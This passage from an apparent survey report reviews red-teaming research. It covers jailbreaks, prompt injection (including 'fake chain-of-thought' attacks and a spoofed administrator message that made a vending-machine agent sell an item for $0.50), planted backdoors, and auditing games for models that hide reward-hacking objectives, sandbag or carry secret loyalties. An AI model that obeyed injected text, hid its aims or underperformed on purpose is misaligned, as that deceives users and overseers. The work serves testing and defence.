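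The Go results are also evidence against the assumption that weaker versions of a system fail in related ways. An adversary that beat an early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones, and the adversary that beat the latest version did poorly against the early one. Wang and colleagues concluded that different versions have their own weaknesses. Early versions were still useful opponents for training an adversary, but a list of their failures would have been a poor guide to the latest version's failures.

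Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program using a vision transformer, which isn't limited to passing information between neighbouring points. It lost to ring attacks too, so Wu's account of liberty counting can't be the full explanation. They suspect that self-play is responsible, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. The program had another weakness that took no search to find. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the professional player Ryan Li used a complicated opening that had troubled earlier programs, and the new one apparently handled it badly too. KataGo had overcome that problem by training on hand-constructed positions, which were not in the new program's training data. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, similar training on particular blind spots continued through 2025.

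## Red-teaming experiments on language models

Attacks on language models often consist of text that anybody could send, just as the Go adversaries won with moves that any player could make. A red-teamer typically starts with a request that the model should refuse, such as one for help with a crime, and tries to get the model to answer it. A prompt that succeeds is a *jailbreak*. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for somebody else.

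### What a perturbation is in text

An image can change by an amount too small to see. Text consists of *tokens* (words or parts of words), and the smallest change replaces, adds or removes one of them. Readers can see such a change, and it may alter the meaning, so a "small" change is much harder to define for text than for images.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used a setup similar to the image case. They trained models to classify texts, for instance as spam or ordinary email, and let an attacker append ten tokens that did not change the correct label. One attack repeatedly drew ten random tokens, much like adding noise to a picture. Another, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), used the gradient to pick promising replacements for single tokens, kept the best one and repeated the process. GCG computes adversarial perturbations in the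 strict sense, and the result is usually a string that no user would type.

Other methods produce ordinary language. An attacking model can rewrite a request, read the answer and try again, and so can a person. A tester can also send the same request repeatedly without changing it, because language models normally choose each token of an answer by chance. The probability of an answer Y to a prompt q is

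P(Y | q) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Repetition involves no search over inputs, which makes it a natural baseline for judging what the other methods add.

Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of requests for which at least one answer counts as harmful. As in random testing, more tries per request make a success more likely, so a method that allows more tries can score higher without better prompts.

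### Repeating a request and optimising it

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) varied optimisation and repetition on four small open models. It used 100 requests from HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Kaur examined. The table shows how many requests produced at least one harmful answer.

| GCG steps, then answers sampled | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 2 7B, hardened | Llama 3 8B, hardened |
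|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, 1 answer | 22% | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 steps, 50 answers | 46% | 44% | 4% | 7% |
| 250 steps, 1 answer | 37% | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| 250 steps, 50 answers | 79% | 87% | 52% | 11% |

Repeating the requests to Llama 3.1 8B with no attack exposed failures on 46% of them after 50 tries and 65% after 1,000. Fifty repeats found more failures than 250 steps of GCG optimisation followed by a single answer. They also took far less computing, since one GCG step takes about as much as 92 answers, and 250 steps about as much as 23,000.

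The hardened Llama 2, which had extra training to refuse even after starting to comply, provides the strongest evidence for optimisation. Sampling fifty answers after five optimisation steps got the model to comply with only 4% of requests, as did sampling one answer after 250 steps. Sampling fifty answers after 250 steps raised this to 52%. A tester who relied mainly on repeated sampling would probably have called this model robust.

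Beyer and colleagues also looked at how the answers changed during an attack. The chance of a harmful answer is

P(harmful) = P(no refusal) · P(harmful | no refusal)

GCG increased how often answers got past the refusal, but those answers were about as harmful early in the attack as late in it. The optimised strings mostly made an existing behaviour more frequent, which explains why repeating prompts could expose much of it on models with weaker safeguards.

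Repetition did even better in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight attacks on three models with 50 requests from AdvBench. On Llama 2, the most successful attack got harmful answers to 30% of the requests, according to a judge model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. Unchanged requests got no harmful answers when the model answered each one once, but when it answered each one 100 times, 50% of them got at least one. An informal check by hand put that last figure at about 42%. The model's first refusal was therefore weak evidence of safety, although the results don't show that the attacks' prompts were worse than plain requests, because the attacks had at most 25 answers per request.

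It is less clear how many repeats are enough. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) concludes that moderate sampling often reveals most of the harmful behaviour observable in practice. Yet on Llama 3.1 8B, going from 50 to 1,000 repeats exposed harmful behaviour on another 19 of every 100 requests.

Disguising a request may add little when a model is weakly guarded. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that 85% of 674 attacks on Llama Scout succeeded. Unaltered requests succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 75% for encoded ones. Only role-play and similar framing did clearly better, at 100%.

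### Attackers that write fluent prompts

An attacking model can also learn from experience. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the later training of its main models. The attacker practised prompt injections and jailbreaks against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. It could try out a draft attack, read the defender's response and revise the draft before submitting it.

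The researchers then gave GPT-Red scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest in which people had attacked several models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. GPT-5.5, which had not been trained as GPT-Red was, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it first.

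The human figure may understate what people can do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that open contests attract many inexperienced participants, who lower the average, and that automated methods often make far more attempts than people do. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

Old human attacks were a poor test of the next model. None of the contest's attacks succeeded when OpenAI replayed them against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. But GPT-5.6 withstood only about 50% to 89% of the attacks in several harder sets, which included strong GPT-Red attacks and kinds of task absent from its training. As with the repaired versions of KataGo, testers needed new attacks to find the remaining failures.

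OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that automated red-teamers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. GPT-Red's developers later met the first problem when they trained an attacker against a single defender and it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses helped. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each of them.

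*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found a similar limit on a smaller scale. Training mostly improved the attacker on the kinds of goal it had trained on, where it succeeded 85% of the time, against 34% for the same sort of model without training. On unfamiliar goals, the rates were 29% and 21%. The untrained model's successful attacks were, on average, slightly more diverse.

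Prompts developed with one model can nevertheless work against others. *AutoRed* (2025) used small models to develop its prompts, which succeeded more often against larger models than existing sets of human-written and automated prompts did. A tester who cannot query a model thousands of times may therefore still find failures with prompts developed with other models. If those prompts all fail, the model may have different weaknesses, as the GPT-Red results suggest.

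### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Jailbreaks written in ordinary language often depend on the attacker being more capable than the target, so they may stop working as models improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, tested this with over 500 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attacking models' safeguards. Each attacker then had up to 25 tries to get the target to comply with each of 50 HarmBench requests, either by rewriting a single prompt or by leading up to the request over several turns.

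They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Success against a given target fell rapidly once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. For an attacker with score a and a target with score t, the gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]

and the median relationship across targets was

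logit(success rate) = 1.5δ − 0.7

The formula predicts that an attacker will succeed on 33% of requests when its score equals the target's. Panfilov and colleagues represented a human red-teamer by a score of 89.8%. For that attacker, the formula predicts a success rate of 62% against a target that scores 80%, 14% against one that scores 95%, and less than 4% against one that scores 98%.

These forecasts depend heavily on the score being a good proxy for skill at attack and defence. It was a poor proxy for the earliest Llama models, which the median excludes, because heavy safety training helped them resist much more capable attackers. Attackers' success also correlated more closely with the test's social-science sections than with its scientific and technical ones, which suggests that persuasion matters.

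Specialised training also affects how well a model finds attacks. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, but on ten data-theft tasks it kept finding new attacks after GPT-5.5 had stalled on the harder tasks. GPT-Red's falling success against GPT-5.6 doesn't show how much capability alone protects a model, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's attacks.

The gap should matter less for methods that don't rely on persuasion. A tester who repeats a request needs no attacking model, and GCG needs access to the weights. Howe and colleagues found that larger size did not reliably protect models without safety training against GCG. On the spam task, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth of its size. But among safety-trained models that had to refuse harmful requests, the larger ones resisted GCG better. Human red-teamers may therefore become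 less effective sooner than computed strings and repetition, though stronger safeguards weaken all three.

### Searching for prompts that might really occur

A common objection to optimised strings is that nobody would send them by accident. One response is to reward the attacker for likely text as well as for harmful results. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, took this idea from tests of aircraft and self-driving cars that search for the most likely route to a failure. Their attacker adds text to a harmless Reddit conversation, and the model under test continues it. The reward is

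R = α·h(s′) + ζ·h(a, s′) + γ·log p(a | s)/len(a)

Here s is the conversation so far, a is the attacker's text and s′ is the model's reply. A safety classifier estimates h, the probability that text is unsafe, for the reply alone and for the attacker's text and the reply together. The last term is the average log-probability that the tested model assigns to each token of the attacker's text. Without that term, gibberish would score as high as plain English if it led to the same reply.

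The weight γ sets the price of unlikely text. At γ = 0.25, an attacker that lowers the average log-probability by 1 has to gain at least 0.25 in the harm terms to benefit. Researchers often report the negative of this average, the *log-perplexity*, which is lower for more likely text. Hardy and colleagues compared their method with four others against Llama 3.1 8B, in a version without the training that makes a model a chat assistant:

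| Source of the attacking text | Average log-perplexity | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter, γ = 0.25 | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Model trained on provocative prompts | 3.53 | 7.4% |
| AdvPrompter, an optimised attacker | 4.42 | 5.7% |
| Prompts that people wrote to provoke harm | 4.28 | 3.0% |
| The model itself, with no training to attack | 3.07 | 2.6% |

ASTPrompter caused unsafe replies 15 times as often as letting the model continue the conversation by itself. The search made the failure easier to find but wasn't necessary to show that it exists, because 2.6% of the unguided replies were unsafe. At that rate, a tester would need only about 114 independent replies for a 95% chance of seeing an unsafe one.

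The likelihood constraint reduces the success rate, since lowering γ yielded more unsafe replies and less likely prompts. Within each method, however, the more likely prompts tended to succeed more often, so testers do not always have to choose between realism and success. Success also carried over between models, as an attacker trained against Mistral 7B got high average harm scores, from 0.66 to 0.76, on all four models in the experiment.

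Likelihood under a model is still an imperfect measure of realism. ASTPrompter's text averaged 0.6 more log-perplexity per token than the model's own. Over 20 tokens, this makes a typical prompt about 160,000 times less probable. Prompts written by people had even higher perplexity, although people do write such things. The likelihood term measures how probable a wording is under the tested model, not how often users will write something with the same effect.

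*Investigator agents*, which the non-profit laboratory Transluce developed, use a related objective. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), the tester chooses a target behaviour y, and a trained model proposes prompts x that could bring it about. The aim is to imitate the distribution of prompts given the behaviour, which by Bayes' rule is

P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) · P(x)

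The first factor rewards success and the second rewards plausible prompts, like the two kinds of term in ASTPrompter. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring prompt could return the same trick every time. Sampling from a distribution should give many different prompts, each with probability proportional to how well it explains the behaviour.

A later Transluce project trains agents to write realistic prompts for behaviours described in words. If a behaviour almost never occurs, nearly every attempt gets no reward and the agent learns nothing, as a Transluce speaker explained in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. The project therefore samples answers from a second model that shows the behaviour more readily. Let r(y) be how fully answer y shows the behaviour, p(y) its probability from the tested model, and q(y) its probability from the second model. A standard inequality gives

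log E_p[r(y)] ≥ E_q[log r(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)]

where each E is an average over answers from the model in the subscript. The right-hand side rises gradually as the tested model becomes more likely to produce such answers, even before it produces any. On 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce describes its version as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model shows the behaviour.

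For security, an injected message is realistic if somebody could put it there, even if it would be extremely unlikely in ordinary traffic. GPT-Red could edit only one tool response or a few unimportant files, such as a search result or a downloaded report, because a real attacker might control those. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke the rules. An AI agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and GPT-Red got it to sell an expensive item for $0.50 by using a message that falsely appeared to come from an administrator. A penalty for unlikely text might have discouraged this attack, even though the attack worked on a real system.

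### Who decides that an attack succeeded

All these success rates depend on a judge, usually another program. Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges to the same eight attacks. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu ranked first, with 96% success, when the judge only checked for phrases typical of refusals, but last, with 2.7%, when a model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the tested models, 31 of 50 answers were only translations of the request back into English.

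In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models had given to 520 AdvBench requests under the GCG attack. One of the researchers labelled all the answers by hand and counted 48 as successful attacks. The attack success rates that the judges reported for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two judges ranked the models in opposite order, although the human labels showed little difference between the models.

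When successes are rare, a few errors by the judge can outnumber them. Checking for refusal phrases found 41 of the 48 successes but also flagged 27 answers that the researcher didn't count as successes, so 40% of its reported successes were false. Repeated sampling makes a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100. A high success rate from repeated sampling is convincing only if someone reads the answers that the judge flagged.

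A judge can also miss an entire kind of failure. OpenAI's moderation classifier missed 35 of the 48 successes. Of those misses, 23 were answers to requests for misinformation, which the classifier has no category for, so more attacks or samples would not have helped it catch them.

### What the instructions leave out

Human choices also shape the search before it begins. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from an open request to make the AI behave badly to detailed lists of harms. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions. An attacking model followed each version to attack five target models, making 22,500 attacks in all.

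Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they didn't. Success was less common when the instructions defined harm explicitly (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium-length ones. Changing the broad type of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model did (1.31).

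More precise instructions sometimes made attacks less successful. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.3% of the time when they named one specific, severe physical harm, probably because the model has stronger safeguards against such requests. A tester who tried only the specific harm could have overestimated the model's safety.

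The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence, because these features came with the five original texts and the results may reflect other differences between those texts. The attackers were also models, and people may respond differently to the same instructions. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, and that an exercise can't certify that a system is free of harms nobody was told to look for. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, since it mainly measured how often attacks succeeded, but the moderation classifier's misinformation errors show how a missing category can hide a failure.

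### New attacks and new kinds of failure

Most of these experiments began with a list of forbidden requests, and an attack succeeded if it got the model to answer one of them. Many such successes may show that a safeguard is weak without revealing any kind of harm that was not already on the list.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new type of attack, which OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought." The injected text imitates the model's own reasoning, so the model treats the attacker's instructions as conclusions it has already reached. The attacks' success rate reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reduced it to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Other researchers independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time.

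This counts as a failure mode because the model repeatedly mistakes someone else's text for its own thoughts, and because developers could train against it. Repeating the same prompt could not have revealed it. A random sample of ordinary documents probably wouldn't have either, because few of them imitate a model's reasoning. Finding it required adversarial search, but not a small perturbation or a string of gibberish.

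Panfilov and colleagues list several strategies that people discovered and that automated methods do not readily produce, including spreading a request over several turns and putting it in the past tense. These strategies worked on many models. People, however, tend to miss the unnatural but effective strings that gradient methods find, so neither approach can fully replace the other.

All of these methods search for harms that someone has already named. An investigator agent needs a description of the behaviour it should elicit, and GPT-Red needs a goal such as stealing data. People who test a model with fewer instructions can notice problems that nobody listed in advance. For example, red-teamers testing the speech mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. The imitation was unintended, so a listener could have noticed it in an ordinary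 conversation.

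## Experiments with deliberately planted failures

When red-teamers find 20 failures in a model, nobody can tell whether those are most of its failures or a small fraction. Researchers can instead plant failures in a model, ask testers to look for them without knowing what they are, and calculate the share of planted failures that a method misses. They can also include models with no planted failures to measure how often the method raises a false alarm.

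The share of planted faults that testers find can also be used to estimate how many unplanted faults a model has. If testers find a share r of the planted faults and n unplanted ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, the model has about n/r unplanted faults in all. For example, a method that finds 58% of the planted faults and 29 unplanted ones has missed about 21 unplanted faults. The estimate is unreliable if one kind is easier to find than the other.

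### Triggers in image classifiers

Researchers often plant a *backdoor*, also called a *trojan*, which makes a model give a particular wrong output whenever the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet classifier by retraining it on partly altered data. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that made the classifier output "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were objects already present in some photographs, so the researchers changed only the labels. For example, they relabelled photographs containing a fork as "cicada". The retrained classifier lost only 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images.

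The researchers then ran nine tools that generate or select images likely to make the classifier give a particular wrong label. For each tool, 100 people used the results to try to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single tool got people above 50% on average. None of the tools worked for the style triggers. The researchers also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier. Even on images that contained a pasted trigger, these tools mostly struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did.

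The study did not test random sampling, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how well it would work. About 1 in 1,500 training images had a fork prominent enough for relabelling. At that rate, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would include about 33. The trigger worked 31% of the time, so the classifier would label about ten of these ordinary photographs "cicada". A tester who looked through every image the classifier labelled "cicada" would probably notice the forks. The smiley face would never appear in ordinary photographs, so finding it requires a search or an inspection of the training data or the model itself.

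A follow-up contest, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), used the same 12 triggers and beat the previous record of 49%. Average scores can obscure large differences between triggers. Using images from the second-best entry, people recognised a pasted clownfish 92% of the time and the fork 85%, but elephant skin only 5% and an apple 3%.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors planted in models. From 2020, the programme had teams build detectors and scored them on models the teams had not seen. Some detectors looked for statistical oddities in the weights. Others used *trigger inversion*, which searches for an input change that sets off a backdoor and is therefore a kind of attack. Trigger inversion was arguably more successful, especially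 as models grew, but it took much more computing.

In most rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged the same 4% to 14% of clean models. Reese and colleagues suspect that some of these models had learned misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. They haven't confirmed this for the flagged models. If they are right, some of the false alarms pointed to real faults that nobody had planted.

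### Ordinary pictures that cause errors

One of the better tools in the 2023 study, SNAFUE, uses synthetic patches to find natural ones. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, describe how it looks for a picture that, pasted into images of one class, makes the classifier answer with another:

1. Compute ten synthetic patches that make, say, photocopiers come out as printers.
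2. Run these patches and about a quarter of a million natural images through the classifier, and record the activity of its last hidden layer for each.
3. Keep the 300 natural images whose activity is most similar to that of a synthetic patch, leaving out any for which "printer" is among the classifier's top ten answers.
4. Paste each one at random positions into 50 pictures of photocopiers, and keep the ten that raise the probability of "printer" the most.

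A patch showing a cat makes the classifier mistake a photocopier for a printer and an envelope for a carton, and a patch showing a young child makes it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. The researchers attribute the envelope and bicycle errors to biases in the training data. SNAFUE also found working patches for all nine earlier hand-designed attacks of this type that they knew of.

For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they then tried to make the classifier mistake its images for the five classes it most often confused with that class. Of the 50,000 natural patches they tested, 6.9% fooled the classifier at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from the middle of pictures of the target class. Pasting part of a printer onto a photocopier ought to make "printer" more likely, and SNAFUE avoids such patches, so this result is less damaging to SNAFUE than it looks.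 Random pictures of other things would have been a fairer comparison. Between unlike classes, such as clothing and traffic, only one patch in 1,000 succeeded at least half the time.

Anyone who knows about the cat and the envelope can reproduce the error with two photographs and no computed perturbation. Perturbations made the error quicker to find. Trying every natural image on 50 pictures would take over 12 million tests for each pair of classes, compared with 15,000 tests after filtering plus the work of computing the synthetic patches. But a cat pasted at random over an envelope is not a natural photograph, so a tester would have to photograph real cats with real envelopes to find out whether the error matters in use. SNAFUE's good score on planted triggers also calls for some caution, because its pool of natural images included the four pasted triggers.

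### Hidden behaviours in language models

With language models, researchers often plant a tendency instead of a fixed trigger and train the model not to admit to it. In an *auditing game*, testers who don't know the tendency try to identify it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

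People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the tester. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations, and others from documents describing it. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

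| What the agent had | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from standard automated test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many generated openings that the model must continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many generated pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
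| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Ordinary chat was enough to find behaviours that appear in many answers. It exposed one model family's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but rarely exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic. The agent identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the versions when it had the model write user messages. The model made up users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed what its training data contained. The most successful tools relied on varied prompts and traces of the training data, not on small computed changes to an input.

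These gains came mostly from the models trained on documents. On the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Tools that read or change a model's internals modestly raised average success on the easiest group, from 40% to 47%. But the quality of the tool seems to matter a lot. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 83% to 91% on the document-trained models with its own honesty tool, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool. The low scores in the table are therefore weak evidence against studying internals.

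Studying the weights has also worked well on fixed triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner, which tries to extract memorised training examples from the model, caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. A tester may also learn about a backdoor without making the model fail. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) suggested phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they pointed to what it was about.

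Other games have gone badly for the testers. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. When the rules allowed the team to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Training on a single correct answer restored the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the normal models too. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), the audits missed a planted loyalty when the testers didn't know whom the model was loyal to, and detection rose only modestly when they did.

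Testers do much better when a fault is large and they know what kind to look for. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and mixed in eight clean models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model whose reversed risk factor had the smallest effect. But the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a short program written to detect them found all 24 flaws.

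The subgroups whose risk the models underestimated made up 6% to 13% of patients, so a random sample of records would have included many of them, but the pattern was hard to notice. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of those that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of the reports that failed described something real but small, while 15% of all the checkable reports matched nothing they could find in the model.

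### A backdoor that testing cannot reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some faults can be planted so that no practical test will find them. In its example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could add a hidden mechanism that approves any application once a few of its digits are changed in the right way, then sell the secret to applicants.

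Their construction uses a *digital signature*. The holder of a secret key can compute a valid signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company treats part of the application as a message m and some unimportant digits z as a possible signature. If h is the honest classifier, the backdoored one is

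h̃(m, z) = the company's chosen answer, if z is a valid signature for m
h̃(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise

Without the secret key, a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which h̃ and h differ. If one candidate signature in 2¹²⁸ is valid, a tester who had tried a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang would have had about a one in a trillion chance of finding a valid signature.

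Black-box adversarial search does no better, because the model responds just as the honest classifier would on every input the tester can find. An attack may find ordinary adversarial examples that the honest classifier already had, but not the backdoor. The proof assumes only that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The result applies only to testers with realistic computing power, since a tester with unlimited computing power could try every signature.

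A tester with the weights might spot the signature check but still couldn't find an input that passes it. For two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor even from testers who have all the weights and training data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Their proofs that these backdoors are undetectable need stronger assumptions. One assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes that it is hard to find a small, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph. Neither proof covers large language models.

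A backdoored classifier can be indistinguishable from one that has no adversarial examples, even though whoever holds the backdoor key can compute an adversarial example near every input. So finding no failures, whether by sampling inputs or by attacking the model, can't show that a model from an untrusted supplier is secure. The remedies that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss don't require detecting the backdoor. A customer can verify how the supplier trained the model, including the random numbers used, or apply randomised smoothing, which works only if the backdoor needs a smaller change than the added noise.

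Attackers who can only tamper with training labels cannot hide a backdoor this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that if a model can learn from labelled examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with the weights and equally many examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. In experiments on four language models, attackers installed a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both accuracies stayed near chance, about 50%. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which a tester who has never seen the model fail doesn't have.

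### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Retraining tends to create a strong link between trigger and output, so Casper and colleagues think real debugging may be much harder than their benchmark. The TrojAI programme tested this by running detectors on backdoors that worked less reliably. In a round with language models, the top four detectors were perfect when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with weaker triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst detector was close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers made little difference. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow retraining changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals, whereas a fault from ordinary training may be more spread out.

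Other planted faults may be unusually hard to find, because people designed them to escape detection. Taylor and colleagues note that their models learned to underperform without reasoning about it in writing. A model that learned to underperform on its own might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to resist the testers.

Planted faults sometimes barely show in a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, and only seven clearly showed their stated behaviour. If a tester finds nothing in one of the other six, the fault may not have been planted successfully. Successful audits can also mislead. Across 163 models with planted biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model put its bias into words and how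 well black-box audits did. An audit that works on models that readily state their biases may do much worse on a bias that affects only a model's decisions.

If real faults are half as easy to find as planted ones, the 29 discoveries in the earlier example imply about 100 real faults, not 50. No experiment so far has measured that ratio. Planted faults are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating how many real faults remain, and even the comparisons can depend on how researchers planted the faults. A method that misses a strong planted fault will probably miss similar weaker ones, but finding a planted fault is weaker evidence that a method will find real ones. The organisers of the 2024 contest described finding trojans as only a basic sanity check, since many real bugs don't resemble them.

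## Replayed conversations and failures seen in real use

When testers use real conversations, any failure they see is the model's own, so they don't have to ask whether a planted fault resembles a natural one. A company that runs a chat assistant has millions of these conversations and can use them to test its next model before release. In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for doing this that applies representative sampling to a chat assistant on a large scale.

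### How the replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
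4. For each kind of misbehaviour, fix the instructions for a grader, which is another model that decides whether an answer shows it. The share of answers the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The rate r(X → Y) is how often model X misbehaves when it continues conversations that began with model Y. It is the forecast of r(X), the rate when people use X itself. For example, if 50 of 200,000 replayed answers contain hateful content, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.

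The two rates can differ if people talk to X about different things than they discussed with Y, or if the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, such as the web pages a search would return. Each replay also covers only one answer, so it doesn't show how users would react to the new model over several turns.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The conversations came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The researchers also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those.

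### Forecasts compared with old failures

OpenAI's existing method was Challenging Prompts, a test set of prompts from real traffic, selected because they had previously caused a model to misbehave. Nobody had optimised the prompts against the new models, so the comparison does not measure how well computed perturbations or a trained attacker would have done.

Both methods covered nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, the real rate of one of these kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Only four of the cases concerned GPT-5.4, and the other nine were reconstructions for models already in use.

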